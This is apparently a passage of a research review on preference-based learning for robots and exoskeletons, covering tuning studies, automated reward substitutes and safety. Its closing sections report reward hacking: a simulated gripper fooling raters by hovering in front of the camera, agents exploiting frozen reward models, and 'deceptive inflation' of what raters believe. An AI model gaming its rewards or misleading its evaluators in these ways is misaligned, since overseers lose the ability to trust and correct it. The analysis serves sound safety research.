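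They asked the wearers instead. Their software chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, each with a stable gait that engineers had computed in advance. It assumed that similar step lengths feel similar, and used the wearer's answers to estimate which curves of comfort against step length were plausible. For each trial, it drew one of these curves at random and tried the step length where that curve peaked. The wearer walked for as long as they liked, said whether this was better or worse than the previous trial, and could also ask for longer or shorter steps. As the answers accumulated, the plausible curves became more alike, and the trials concentrated on the step lengths the wearer liked.

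Three able-bodied people completed 20 trials each. They then walked with the step lengths that the software had ranked best, middling and worst, without knowing which was which. All three put them in the predicted order, a result that guessing would produce once in 216 tries. The test was fairly easy, though, because the three step lengths were chosen to feel different.

Walking involves more than step length, and six settings with ten values each give a million possible gaits, too many for the software to reconsider after every answer. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, avoided this by searching along lines. Each time, the software draws a line in a random direction through the best gait found so far, and considers only the gaits on that line and those the wearer has already tried or suggested.

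Six able-bodied volunteers each tried 30 gaits in about an hour, which gave at most 29 comparisons per person, plus any suggestions. Each volunteer then compared the gait the software had chosen with four random ones, without being told that the learning had ended. The chosen gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons: all four for four volunteers, three for another and one for the last. This shows that the method usually finds a good gait within an hour, but not that the gait is better than one a trained technician would pick, because it was compared only with random gaits.

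The same study gives the best evidence that no single formula describes comfort. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues compared the volunteers' choices with two opposed measures of stability. One favours a dynamic walk, in which the body keeps falling forward and catching itself, and the other favours keeping the body's weight over the feet. The dynamic measure predicted all of one volunteer's choices but only an eighth of another's. The static measure predicted half of the first volunteer's choices and all of the second's, so a reward written to suit one of them would have made the other uncomfortable.

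Learning each wearer's preferences from scratch takes time, and data from earlier wearers can help. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that this requires collecting preferences from many people first. Elliott Rouse and others at the University of Michigan had such data from an earlier experiment, and in a 2023 study they used it to train a network that ranks possible settings for a pair of ankle exoskeletons. The settings control how strongly the device pushes, when the push peaks, and how it builds up and fades.

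Fourteen people walked in these exoskeletons and chose between pairs of settings up to 50 times. According to University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, most were repeatedly picking the same setting by the 45th choice. In a final test against ten random but plausible settings, they preferred the learned one about nine times in ten. Industry was already funding this kind of feedback research in 2023. Google's "moonshot" laboratory X and its robotics group helped pay for the study, and Skip Innovations, a spinoff of Google's parent Alphabet, has licensed the idea.

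A simpler alternative to comparisons is to let wearers adjust the device themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 healthy people use a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton while walking on a treadmill. Participants took an average of 11 minutes to settle on a favourite setting. With that setting, they used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the exoskeleton with its motors producing no torque, and an estimated 13.1% less than when they walked without the exoskeleton.

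Most of that saving may not depend on personal tuning. When Schäfer and colleagues shifted people's favourite timings by up to 8% of a stride, energy use did not change significantly. But the favourites differed between people by as much as 22.5% of a stride, so a single setting for everyone might still have suited some of them badly. The study suggests that a learning algorithm may not be needed when there are only a few settings and the wearer can feel what each one does. It should help more when there are six interacting settings, or when the wearer cannot easily work a control.

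A wearer's preferred setting can also change when they speed up or lift something heavier. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, tested whether answers given at one speed or load can help estimate preferences at another. They reanalysed recorded answers from nine healthy adults with ankle and elbow exoskeletons. When each person had tried five settings per condition, sharing answers between nearby conditions brought the estimated preferences closer to those estimated from all the data. The correlation rose from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Matching this without sharing would have taken about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow. Sharing made the estimates worse in simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions. Nobody has yet shown that sharing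 answers gives a wearer a better setting during a session.

### What patients prefer and what helps them

Healthy volunteers are easy to recruit, but many of these devices are for patients. Tucker has since used comparisons to find preferred Atalante gaits for two people with paraplegia. This shows that the method can be used in a clinic, but two people are too few to estimate how often it would work.

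For patients in rehabilitation, comfort may also be the wrong goal. Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, studied nine stroke survivors using a device that helps the foot push off the ground. They recorded how each patient moved with different settings and which settings the patient preferred, and collected 96 sets of preferences from 36 clinicians. They then modelled tuning the device for either movement or preference alone, and found that the best settings for one scored poorly on the other.

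Fewer than five features of a patient's movement were enough to predict their preferences well, so the preferences were not arbitrary. But the features varied a great deal from person to person. Choe and colleagues therefore propose settings that combine preference with movement quality. In their models, this compromise was clearly more popular than the settings with the best movement, and it did not make movement worse. The comparison used only recorded data, so no patient has yet walked with the compromise settings.

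Artificial legs show a similar conflict, although here people stated their preferences directly and no algorithm learned from comparisons. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, researchers adjusted a powered ankle while two users described what they liked. Both users spent more energy walking with the resulting settings than with any others tested. One said his chosen setting was comfortable from the start but "didn't feel good later", a change that a person comparing two short walks could not report.

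Familiarity can also affect the answers. *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control* describes a user of a powered knee and ankle who asked for large changes to its walking controller and could easily feel them. When he tried both versions without knowing which was which, he preferred the original, probably because he had used it for so long. More comparisons of the same kind would not have corrected this, but a few weeks of practice with the new version might have.

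### Choosing the question in a simulated car

Like exoskeleton wearers, passengers can judge behavior that they could not have programmed. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Chandrayee Basu, Dragan and others found that people preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, so a car that imitated its owner would have learned the wrong style.

The cost of asking is the reason that Sadigh's 2017 software for simulated cars picks the comparison that should rule out the most possible rewards. It describes a stretch of driving $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars, and assumes that the driver's reward is a weighted sum, $R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \phi(\xi)$. Only the weights $\omega$ are uncertain, and the software creates the pair of trajectories $S$ that solves

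$$\max_{S}\; \min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[1 - P(q \mid \omega, S)\big],$$

where $q$ is the answer. The expression in brackets is the share of a possible set of weights that answer $q$ would rule out. Taking the minimum over $q$ means that the question has to be useful whichever answer the person gives. This approach is called volume removal.

When a person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, volume removal can score a question that teaches the software nothing as highly as an informative one. Suppose the software thinks a passenger is equally likely to care mostly about speed or mostly about distance from other cars. If it shows two nearly identical rides, either kind of passenger would choose at random, so each answer has a probability of 50% and appears to rule out half of the possibilities. If it instead shows a fast ride close to other traffic and a slow ride well away from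 it, a passenger who cares about speed would pick the fast ride 95% of the time, and one who cares about distance would pick it 5% of the time. Averaged over the two kinds of passenger, each answer again has a probability of 50%, so volume removal gives both questions the same score.

Bıyık and his co-workers replaced this rule with one based on information gain:

$$I(q;\omega) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega)\big].$$

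Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty in the software's prediction of the answer, and the second is how unsure the passenger would be. For the identical rides, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the contrasting rides, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is only 0.29, so the gain is 0.71 bits. The best question is therefore one that the passenger finds easy but whose answer the software cannot predict.

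According to Bıyık, this rule made learning about ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods such as volume removal. It can also be used to determine when another question is no longer worth the effort. Needing fewer answers matters most when each one is hard to get. With an exoskeleton, for example, every question requires another walk, and his group has used the rule there too. The drawback is computing time, because the software has to solve an optimisation problem before each question. Choosing questions in batches reduces that time.

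Carmakers and robotaxi companies have begun to publish related work. In 2025, Waymo released recordings of rare driving situations, along with human raters' scores for several possible paths for the car. Researchers can use the scores to test whether their models choose paths that people consider good. In the same year, researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto described TrajHF, which uses human feedback to adapt a model that generates driving paths to different driving styles. They tested it on a benchmark built from recorded driving.

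Neither publication confirms that human preferences trained the software in cars on public roads. Waymo's scores are a public test for other people's models, and its raters scored each path individually rather than comparing paths. A good result on recorded driving also doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to the car's new path.

### Drones and fast jets

Comparisons suit aerobatics because much of its quality is a matter of style. In 2025, Colin Merk, Davide Scaramuzza and others trained small simulated drones to fly manoeuvres such as the powerloop, a vertical loop under power, and then repeated the manoeuvres with real drones. Learning from preferences with their improved reward model reached about 88% of the performance achieved with a carefully written reward, compared with 55% for an older preference method.

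That evaluation uses the written reward as the standard, so the written reward is bound to look good. But the written reward agreed with people's choices between flights only about 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the drones that scored highest on it were not reliably the ones people thought flew best. This is some of the clearest evidence outside exoskeletons that people's comparisons can carry information a written reward has missed.

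Work on piloted aircraft has a direct military connection. Tom Bewley and others at the University of Bristol worked with the defence company Thales to capture how fast-jet pilots handle their aircraft. Their method uses comparisons between simulated flights to build a reward tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on things such as distance or altitude. Each path through the tests ends in a reward. An instructor can read the tree to see why one flight scored higher than another, which is much harder with a neural network.

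Policies trained with reward trees did about as well as policies trained with neural network reward models. But the answers came from programs with known rewards, so the results show that a readable model can recover a written standard. Testing whether it can capture what an experienced pilot means by good handling would require answers from pilots.

### New tasks, better settings and recovered rewards

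Comparisons have played three different roles in these studies.

| What the comparisons did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Taught behaviour that had no written reward | Simulated backflips |
| Tuned a machine that already worked | Exoskeletons for the leg and elbow |
| Recovered a reward that someone had already written | PEBBLE and PAWS on walking, Bewley's simulated jets |

The drones belong partly in the first row and partly in the last, because a written reward for their manoeuvres existed but agreed poorly with people's preferences. PrefO2O is closest to the last row. People supplied its labels, but the researchers judged the result by the written reward for walking. Sadigh's simulated car mostly belongs with tuning, because the software could already plan a path and needed only the weights.

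The first row is the strongest case for calling this research an advance in capability, but it has almost no results from outside simulation. The studies in the last row make a method more efficient, which might one day matter for harder tasks, but their machines learned only what engineers could already have taught them. Most of the evidence from people using real machines is in the middle row. Atalante could walk before anyone compared two gaits, and engineers had already limited the choice to stable ones, so the wearer's answers could make it more comfortable without risking a fall. Limiting the choice this way makes mistaken answers much less dangerous, but the protection depends on the constraints the engineers wrote.

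## How much can be done without people comparing

Most of the real robots described so far got their basic skills from engineers or from demonstrations. A sceptic could conclude that human comparisons play a minor part in robotics. If so, research on them does little to speed up the spread of robots or to make them safe, because developers can get the same behaviour in other ways.

Developers have four main substitutes for human comparisons: rewards that engineers write for use in simulation, large numbers of demonstrations, rewards that a language model writes, and judgements that a model makes in place of a person. All four reduce the work of comparing clips, but each still involves human judgement.

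### Written rewards and simulation

Most walking robots learn in a simulator from a reward that engineers wrote, and the trained policy is then run on the real robot. A typical reward adds points for moving at the requested speed and subtracts points for falling, jerky movement and large joint torques. The simulator computes all of these exactly, including the torques, which people can't see in a video clip. It can also run many robots at once, and engineers vary the friction and weight between them so that the policy also works on a real floor. For ordinary walking, this works well enough that a company has little reason to ask people to compare clips.

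Writing a reward works less well when the simulator has no simple measure of success. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of folding cloth, where a written reward has to track many points on the fabric, and those points can change from one folding task to the next.

Writing a reward also takes more human judgement than the finished formula shows. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of RL researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Trial and error usually means training a robot, watching it, changing the formula and watching again. An engineer who keeps the second formula because the robot now drags its feet less has compared two behaviours, although that comparison never becomes training data. Robots can therefore learn from written rewards without recorded comparisons,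 but the people who design the rewards still compare behaviours.

### Demonstrations in large numbers

Many laboratories have pooled their recordings in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Policies trained on collections like this can attempt tasks they have never seen, but they often fail. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained on a large set of demonstrations and gave it two new tasks on a real robot arm. It moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of attempts and opened a drawer in 10%. After RL in which a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, the rates rose to 75% and 90%.

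Two tasks are too few to show how well demonstrations work in general, but adding success labels again improved results a great deal over imitation alone, as it had for the laundry-folding robots. This supports the sceptic, because the improvement came without people comparing anything.

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind announced a vision-language-action (VLA) model that it describes as its most capable, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. That description does not cover the feedback used in training, so it does not show how much human comparisons matter.

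Comparisons may also contribute indirectly. Some language models, such as ChatGPT, learned from people's comparisons of text. If such a model controls a robot, those comparisons affect the robot's behaviour even when nobody has compared clips of the robot.

Large collections also contain poor recordings, so the good ones have to be selected. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model, Robometer, for this purpose on recordings of a two-armed robot that an operator had steered through many unlabelled activities. The model selected 100 short stretches that seemed relevant to a task, and a pretrained policy then trained on them. On two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer, the resulting policies succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best alternative selection. The other methods also found relevant stretches, but more of theirs showed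 failures or clumsy attempts.

### Rewards written by a language model

Eureka automates the engineer's trial and error. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward code. The search then ran as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. An RL algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A separate formula, the fitness function, scores how well each policy does the task.
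4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

GPT-4 wrote up to 400 reward functions for each task, over five searches of five rounds each. Without the summaries in step 4, performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% on average, probably because a single score shows that a reward is bad but not which term is at fault.

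The tests covered 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot, including four-legged walkers, drones and five-fingered hands. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by experts on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, since they also report that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. Many of its rewards were quite unlike the experts', and some of the best were negatively correlated with them. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen after first practising turning it to random positions.

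These results are strong evidence that a language model can do much of the reward shaping, but weaker evidence that it can decide what the robot should do, because the people who built the benchmark supplied the fitness function. On the 20 two-handed tasks, that function was a simple test of success, and Eureka's contribution was to find a reward that led the robot to pass it.

Ma and colleagues also tested a case where the fitness function might not capture what people want. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The researchers then showed 20 people videos of this runner and the one from the ordinary search, in random order. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human advice, which was slightly slower but had a gait that looked safer and more stable. Neither runner was trained on human comparisons,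 but the researchers needed comparisons to find out which one people preferred.

Eureka needs a simulator whose code exposes the positions and speeds of everything relevant to the task. In a 2024 successor, DrEureka, the language model also set how much to vary the simulator's physics, and a policy trained this way kept a real four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball. But a robot that handles laundry using only a camera may have no suitable variables for the reward code to use.

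### Judgements from vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images, so it can judge a robot without access to a simulator's code. Wang, Sun and colleagues used one to replace the person in the 2017 training loop. Their software picks two camera images from the robot's practice and asks the model to describe how well each achieves a goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole". It then asks the model to use that description to choose the first image, the second image or no clear difference. The software drops the unclear pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the rest.

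On six of seven simulated tasks, robots trained on a vision-language model's comparisons did as well as or better than robots trained on comparisons that a program made from the benchmark's written reward. The exception was folding cloth. When the task was to sweep a cube into a hole, the model's comparisons worked better than the program's, probably because the written reward also gave points for grasping the cube, which the robot did not need to do.

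Comparisons also worked better than scores, as they had for people. When the vision-language model scored single images from 0 to 1 instead, robots trained on those scores did worse on every task. For the drawer task, the vision-language model gave most images a 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything.

The study did not compare the vision-language model with human raters. Its tasks suited the model because a single image can show whether a drawer is open, though not whether the robot yanked it. In three of the tasks, the researchers made the robot invisible so that the model would focus on the object. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) extended the approach to real robots, and *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trained policies directly on a model's preferences.

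Lee and colleagues provide the direct test against people that the earlier work lacked, although their model, RoboReward, gives scores instead of comparisons. RoboReward rates a video of a complete attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Training it requires examples of failure, which collections of demonstrations mostly lack. The researchers made some by changing the instruction paired with a successful video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. They made others by cutting successful videos short.

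They then ran RL on the real arm with three sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person's success labels | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. Across both tasks, the person's labels led to 33 successes in 40 trials and RoboReward's scores led to 26, a difference of 17.5 percentage points with a 95% interval of about −1 to 36. People were probably still the better judges, but the trials leave some doubt. RoboReward's lead over Google's general robotics model is much clearer, at 37.5 points with a 95% interval of about 17 to 58.

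That second comparison is already dated. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the newer version of Google's model as a step change in video understanding, so a general model may now need less special training to judge robots well.

### Comparisons from known outcomes, wrong instructions and rewound video

Robometer brings back comparisons, on a much larger scale, without asking anyone for a new preference. Its training set has just over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. That count includes some recordings more than once, from different cameras or cut into shorter steps. Comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. In a failed attempt, the robot may get close to the goal, slip back and try again, so it is hard to say how far along it was at each moment, but much easier to say that the attempt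 went worse than a success.

The comparisons come from three sources:

- **Known outcomes.** Two attempts have the same instruction, and one succeeded or scored higher. That attempt is the better one.
- **Wrong instructions.** Two videos show different tasks, and the software picks one of the two instructions. The video that matches it is the better one.
- **Rewound video.** The software plays part of a successful video backwards, so that a cup the robot has put down rises off the table again. The forward version is the better one.

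Training minimises the sum of three losses. For the first, the network watches two videos and gives a probability $q$ that the first is better. With $y=1$ if it is and $y=0$ if not, the preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\big[y \log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\big].$$

A pair adds 0.22 to the loss if the network gives the better video a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if it gives the worse one 80%. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, which scores each clip separately, this network takes both videos as input together and can use the differences between them.

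The progress loss gives the reward a fixed scale, which comparisons cannot do. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, frame $t$ has a target of $t/T$, so a frame three quarters of the way through should score 0.75. The network spreads its prediction over ten levels between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_{t,i}\log \hat p_{t,i},$$

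where $p_{t,i}$ is the share of the target on level $i$ and $\hat p_{t,i}$ is the predicted share. In a rewound video the target falls again, and in a video with the wrong instruction it stays at 0.

The success loss trains the network to recognise when the task is finished:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\big[s_t\log \hat s_t + (1-s_t)\log(1-\hat s_t)\big].$$

Here $s_t$ is 1 if the task is complete at frame $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat s_t$ is the predicted probability. The weights $w_t$ compensate for unfinished frames far outnumbering finished ones.

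When a robot practises with Robometer, its reward is the predicted progress, and the success prediction ends the attempt. The robot never receives the preference output. Comparisons help only because all three outputs share one network, so training it to tell a good attempt from a bad one also changes how it scores progress.

Liang and colleagues measured that effect on recordings from scenes outside the training set. They asked how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's $\tau$:

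$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

| Training | Ranking agreement ($\tau$) | Average reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts added as well | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, these values mean that the three versions put about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs in the right order. The middle row is the most informative because that version had no failed attempts to learn from. Software made its comparisons from successful recordings by rewinding them or matching them with the wrong instruction. All three versions followed progress through successful videos about equally well, so the gain was in recognising failure. Rewinding contributed most. Without it, the full model's agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

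Robometer also compared pairs of attempts far more accurately than a general model did. Following the approach of Wang, Sun and colleagues, Liang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare attempts of different quality from their final images. It was right 55.5% of the time, against 82.5% for Robometer. Some of that gap exists because Robometer was given the whole video.

The better rewards also helped a real robot. A pretrained policy had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a table in a cluttered scene, and it succeeded 20% of the time. Within 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it reached 85%. With RoboReward it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave a full score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which also ended the attempt early. On a two-step task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward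 left it at 20%.

With 20 trials per figure, the confidence interval for the rise from 20% to 85% is about 41 to 88 percentage points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment shows that a robot can improve quickly without a person's labels. It doesn't show that the robot improves as much as it would with them, because no robot in the experiment learned from such labels.

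### Training signal or human oversight

A comparison can serve as both a training signal and a form of human oversight. As a training signal, it trains a network to score one behaviour above another, and the calculation is the same whether or not a person supplied the answer. As oversight, it lets a person see what the machine is doing and change what it learns next. Each answer in the 2017 experiments served both purposes. Robometer uses comparisons as a training signal without a person making them, so they no longer provide that oversight.

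Most of the rise in ranking agreement came from comparisons that no person had judged, which strengthens the case that preference learning is mainly capability research. A developer can keep the gain in capability while saving the cost of raters. The claim to human oversight also becomes weaker, because Leike and colleagues' safety case depends on people seeing behaviour and recognising it as good even when they cannot specify what good behaviour is.

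The sceptic is therefore mostly right that today's robots can gain their skills without human comparisons, but less right about how they carry out their tasks. In all three of Robometer's sources, the better attempt is the one that got further with the instructed task. If a robot sets a plate down gently in one video and drops it the last few centimetres in another, both can count as complete, and rewinding the videos gives no information about the difference. Torne and colleagues captured that difference by asking people separately about care.

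Their raters also changed their criteria. In early rounds of folding shorts, they judged whether each fold happened. Once the robot folded reliably, they judged wrinkles and the final alignment. A reward model that nobody updates applies the same standard throughout. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward model cannot sense contact force and has not learned to recognise dangerous situations. They suggest adding an output trained on safety labels, which someone would have to provide.

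Defenders of automated feedback can reply that people still choose the data, the instructions and the definition of success, which is true of every method here. People wrote Eureka's fitness functions and the goals for the vision-language models. For Robometer, operators steered robots through the demonstrations, and the researchers watched ten videos from each data source to mark when the task was actually finished. A small part of Robometer's training set also contains people's judgements of rival attempts, because some of its known outcomes are scores that human evaluators gave while testing robot policies against one another.

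These choices give people real control, but people make most of them before the robot starts practising. Anyone who defines success in advance has to foresee what could go wrong, the same difficulty that made written rewards unreliable. Plain language makes this easier because a vision-language model can fill in some of what an instruction leaves out, but it does so using what it learned in its own training. Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that a robot may inherit the model's biases, and advise developers to examine the robot's behaviour before using it where safety matters.

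That advice suggests a way to keep some oversight after people have stopped supplying the training data. Developers could show people pairs of clips from the trained robot and count how often their choices agree with the reward model. If agreement is around 82%, about 230 pairs would be enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, which is a third of the 700 comparisons that each simulated robot needed in 2017. Some pairs would have to show two successful attempts that differ in care, force or closeness to people, because Robometer's training covers those cases least.

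## Whether a goal learned from people is safer than a written one

Checking a reward model against people's choices is only worth the effort if those choices lead to safer behaviour than a formula would. "Safer" can mean at least three things. A table-cleaning robot has physical safety if it doesn't hit, cut or scald anyone. It has fidelity to its user's wishes if it does what the user wants, such as leaving a handwritten note where it is. Safety from much more capable systems means that people could keep control of a machine that plans better than they do. A robot can have one of these without the others. A robot that never moves is physically safe but doesn't do what its user wants, and one that rushes hot coffee to an impatient owner may be doing exactly what the owner asked while risking scalding someone.

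Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, catalogued what can go wrong with the method, mostly with language models in mind. They also credit it with a safety advantage over hand-written rewards, because it can reduce reward hacking. The early experiments show that it does not eliminate reward hacking.

### Reward hacking with human feedback

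The best-known failure involved a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object. According to OpenAI, the robot instead held its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The raters were fooled because they were judging from video. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

Hacking can also happen when every comparison is answered correctly. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, with a program giving the answers. In the video game Pong, the resulting reward model captured only part of the goal. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball going back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

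Ibarz and colleagues found similar problems in 2018 with reward models that had already trained successful agents. They froze these models and used them to train new agents from scratch on nine Atari games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the reward models, and the scores the models gave them kept rising while their game scores collapsed.

Raters can also cause trouble by trying to help. In the same study, they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless movement because it earned reward. Raters also shaped the reward when they taught the Ant robot to stand before running, but there it helped, perhaps because they had an explicit rule to follow.

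### Raters who see only part of the scene

The gripper's trick is an example of a general problem that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed mathematically. They assume that a rater sees only an observation $o(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$, such as the view from one camera, and forms a belief $B$ about what really happened. If $G$ is the true value of a trajectory, the rater's answers reflect

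$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big],$$

which is the average value of everything the rater thinks might have happened. With enough comparisons, ordinary preference-based learning recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, and the policy learns to produce whatever looks best.

To apply this to the gripper, suppose a successful grasp is worth 1 and a failure 0. Real attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the rater can see when they fail. On camera, a successful grasp looks the same as a hand hovering in front of the object, and a rater who sees that picture believes it is a grasp with probability $b$. The robot can also grasp the object and hold it up to the camera, which removes all doubt but wastes time worth 0.2.

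| Behaviour | True average value | Apparent value, trusting rater ($b=0.8$) | Apparent value, sceptical rater ($b=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Hover in front of the object | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Grasp and hold up to the camera | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With the trusting rater, the robot learns to hover. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the robot's behaviour more than they would overestimate the best policy, which makes the behaviour appear more valuable. The definition does not require any intention to deceive. With the sceptical rater, the robot learns to hold up every object it grasps. They call this overjustification, because the robot gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating its behaviour.

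An ordinary grasp never scores highest in this example, however much the rater trusts the picture, because it looks no better than hovering when it succeeds and worse when it misses. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and the policy that looks best is not truly the best, then that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Asking raters to be more suspicious may therefore replace one fault with the other. Better visibility removes both faults. For example, if white lines let the rater tell hovering from grasping, hovering scores 0 and an ordinary grasp scores highest, at 0.60.

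Software could instead try to correct for what the rater cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations in which a program played the rater. Standard learning found the best policy in none of them, while learning with a correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. The correction can fail because the rater's answers can lack the necessary information. If the trusting rater never sees the object from another angle, their answers show only that the picture shared by the grasp and the hover is worth 0.8 on average. That fits both a grasp worth 1 with a hover worth 0 and a grasp worth 0.75 with a hover worth 1.

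Casper and colleagues classify partial visibility as a tractable problem, which seems right for camera angles. Robot arms now often have a wrist camera as well as a fixed one, so the hand is less likely to block the view of an object. But more cameras will not show a rater how hard the hand is squeezing.

### Rewards that depend on the wrong feature

A rater who sees everything and answers perfectly can still produce a bad reward model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. A program gave the answers according to a written reward. The models then predicted its answers to new comparisons very well, but they were poor guides for training a robot:

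| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot shows how this happens. Let $d$ be how many centimetres the spoon is in front of the patient's mouth. The robot should bring $d$ to zero, so a sensible reward is $-|d|$. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, where $d$ is positive and $-|d|$ equals $-d$. The comparisons therefore did little to distinguish the two formulas, and the model learned something closer to $-d$. When the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, $-|d|$ gives −20 but $-d$ gives +20, so the robot scored best by moving the spoon past the patient's face and behind their head.

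The RL algorithm found what the reward model favoured, so this was not a failure of the algorithm. The learned reward gave the bad feeding policy 277 points and the good one 124, while the written reward gave them −27 and 129. A high score on held-out comparisons does little to rule out this problem, because those comparisons come from the same kinds of behaviour as the training data, and optimisation pushes the robot towards other kinds. In some of the tests, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

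The reward model's input also has to include what people care about. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had all the relevant information. When Tien and colleagues removed the food particles from the model's input, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the written reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. Sensors good enough for controlling a robot may therefore be inadequate for learning its reward.

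As in the drone experiments, the written reward was also the measure of success, so these results cannot show that engineers write better rewards than those learned from people's comparisons. But even thousands of correct answers were not enough to recover a goal that somebody had already written down.

One remedy is to ask people why they chose a clip. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, the reward model may learn to prefer red. Their method turns each clip and each stated reason into a list of numbers, $\phi$ and $\psi$, and splits the clip's list in two:

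$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

The part $\phi_{\parallel}$ lies in the direction of the reason, and $\phi_{\perp}$ is everything else. If a clip is described by size and colour as (3, 2) and the reason "it is larger" points along size as (1, 0), the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 2). Training fits the rewards from the first part to the person's choice. The stricter version of the method also pushes the rewards from the second part to be equal for both clips, so colour can't account for the choice.

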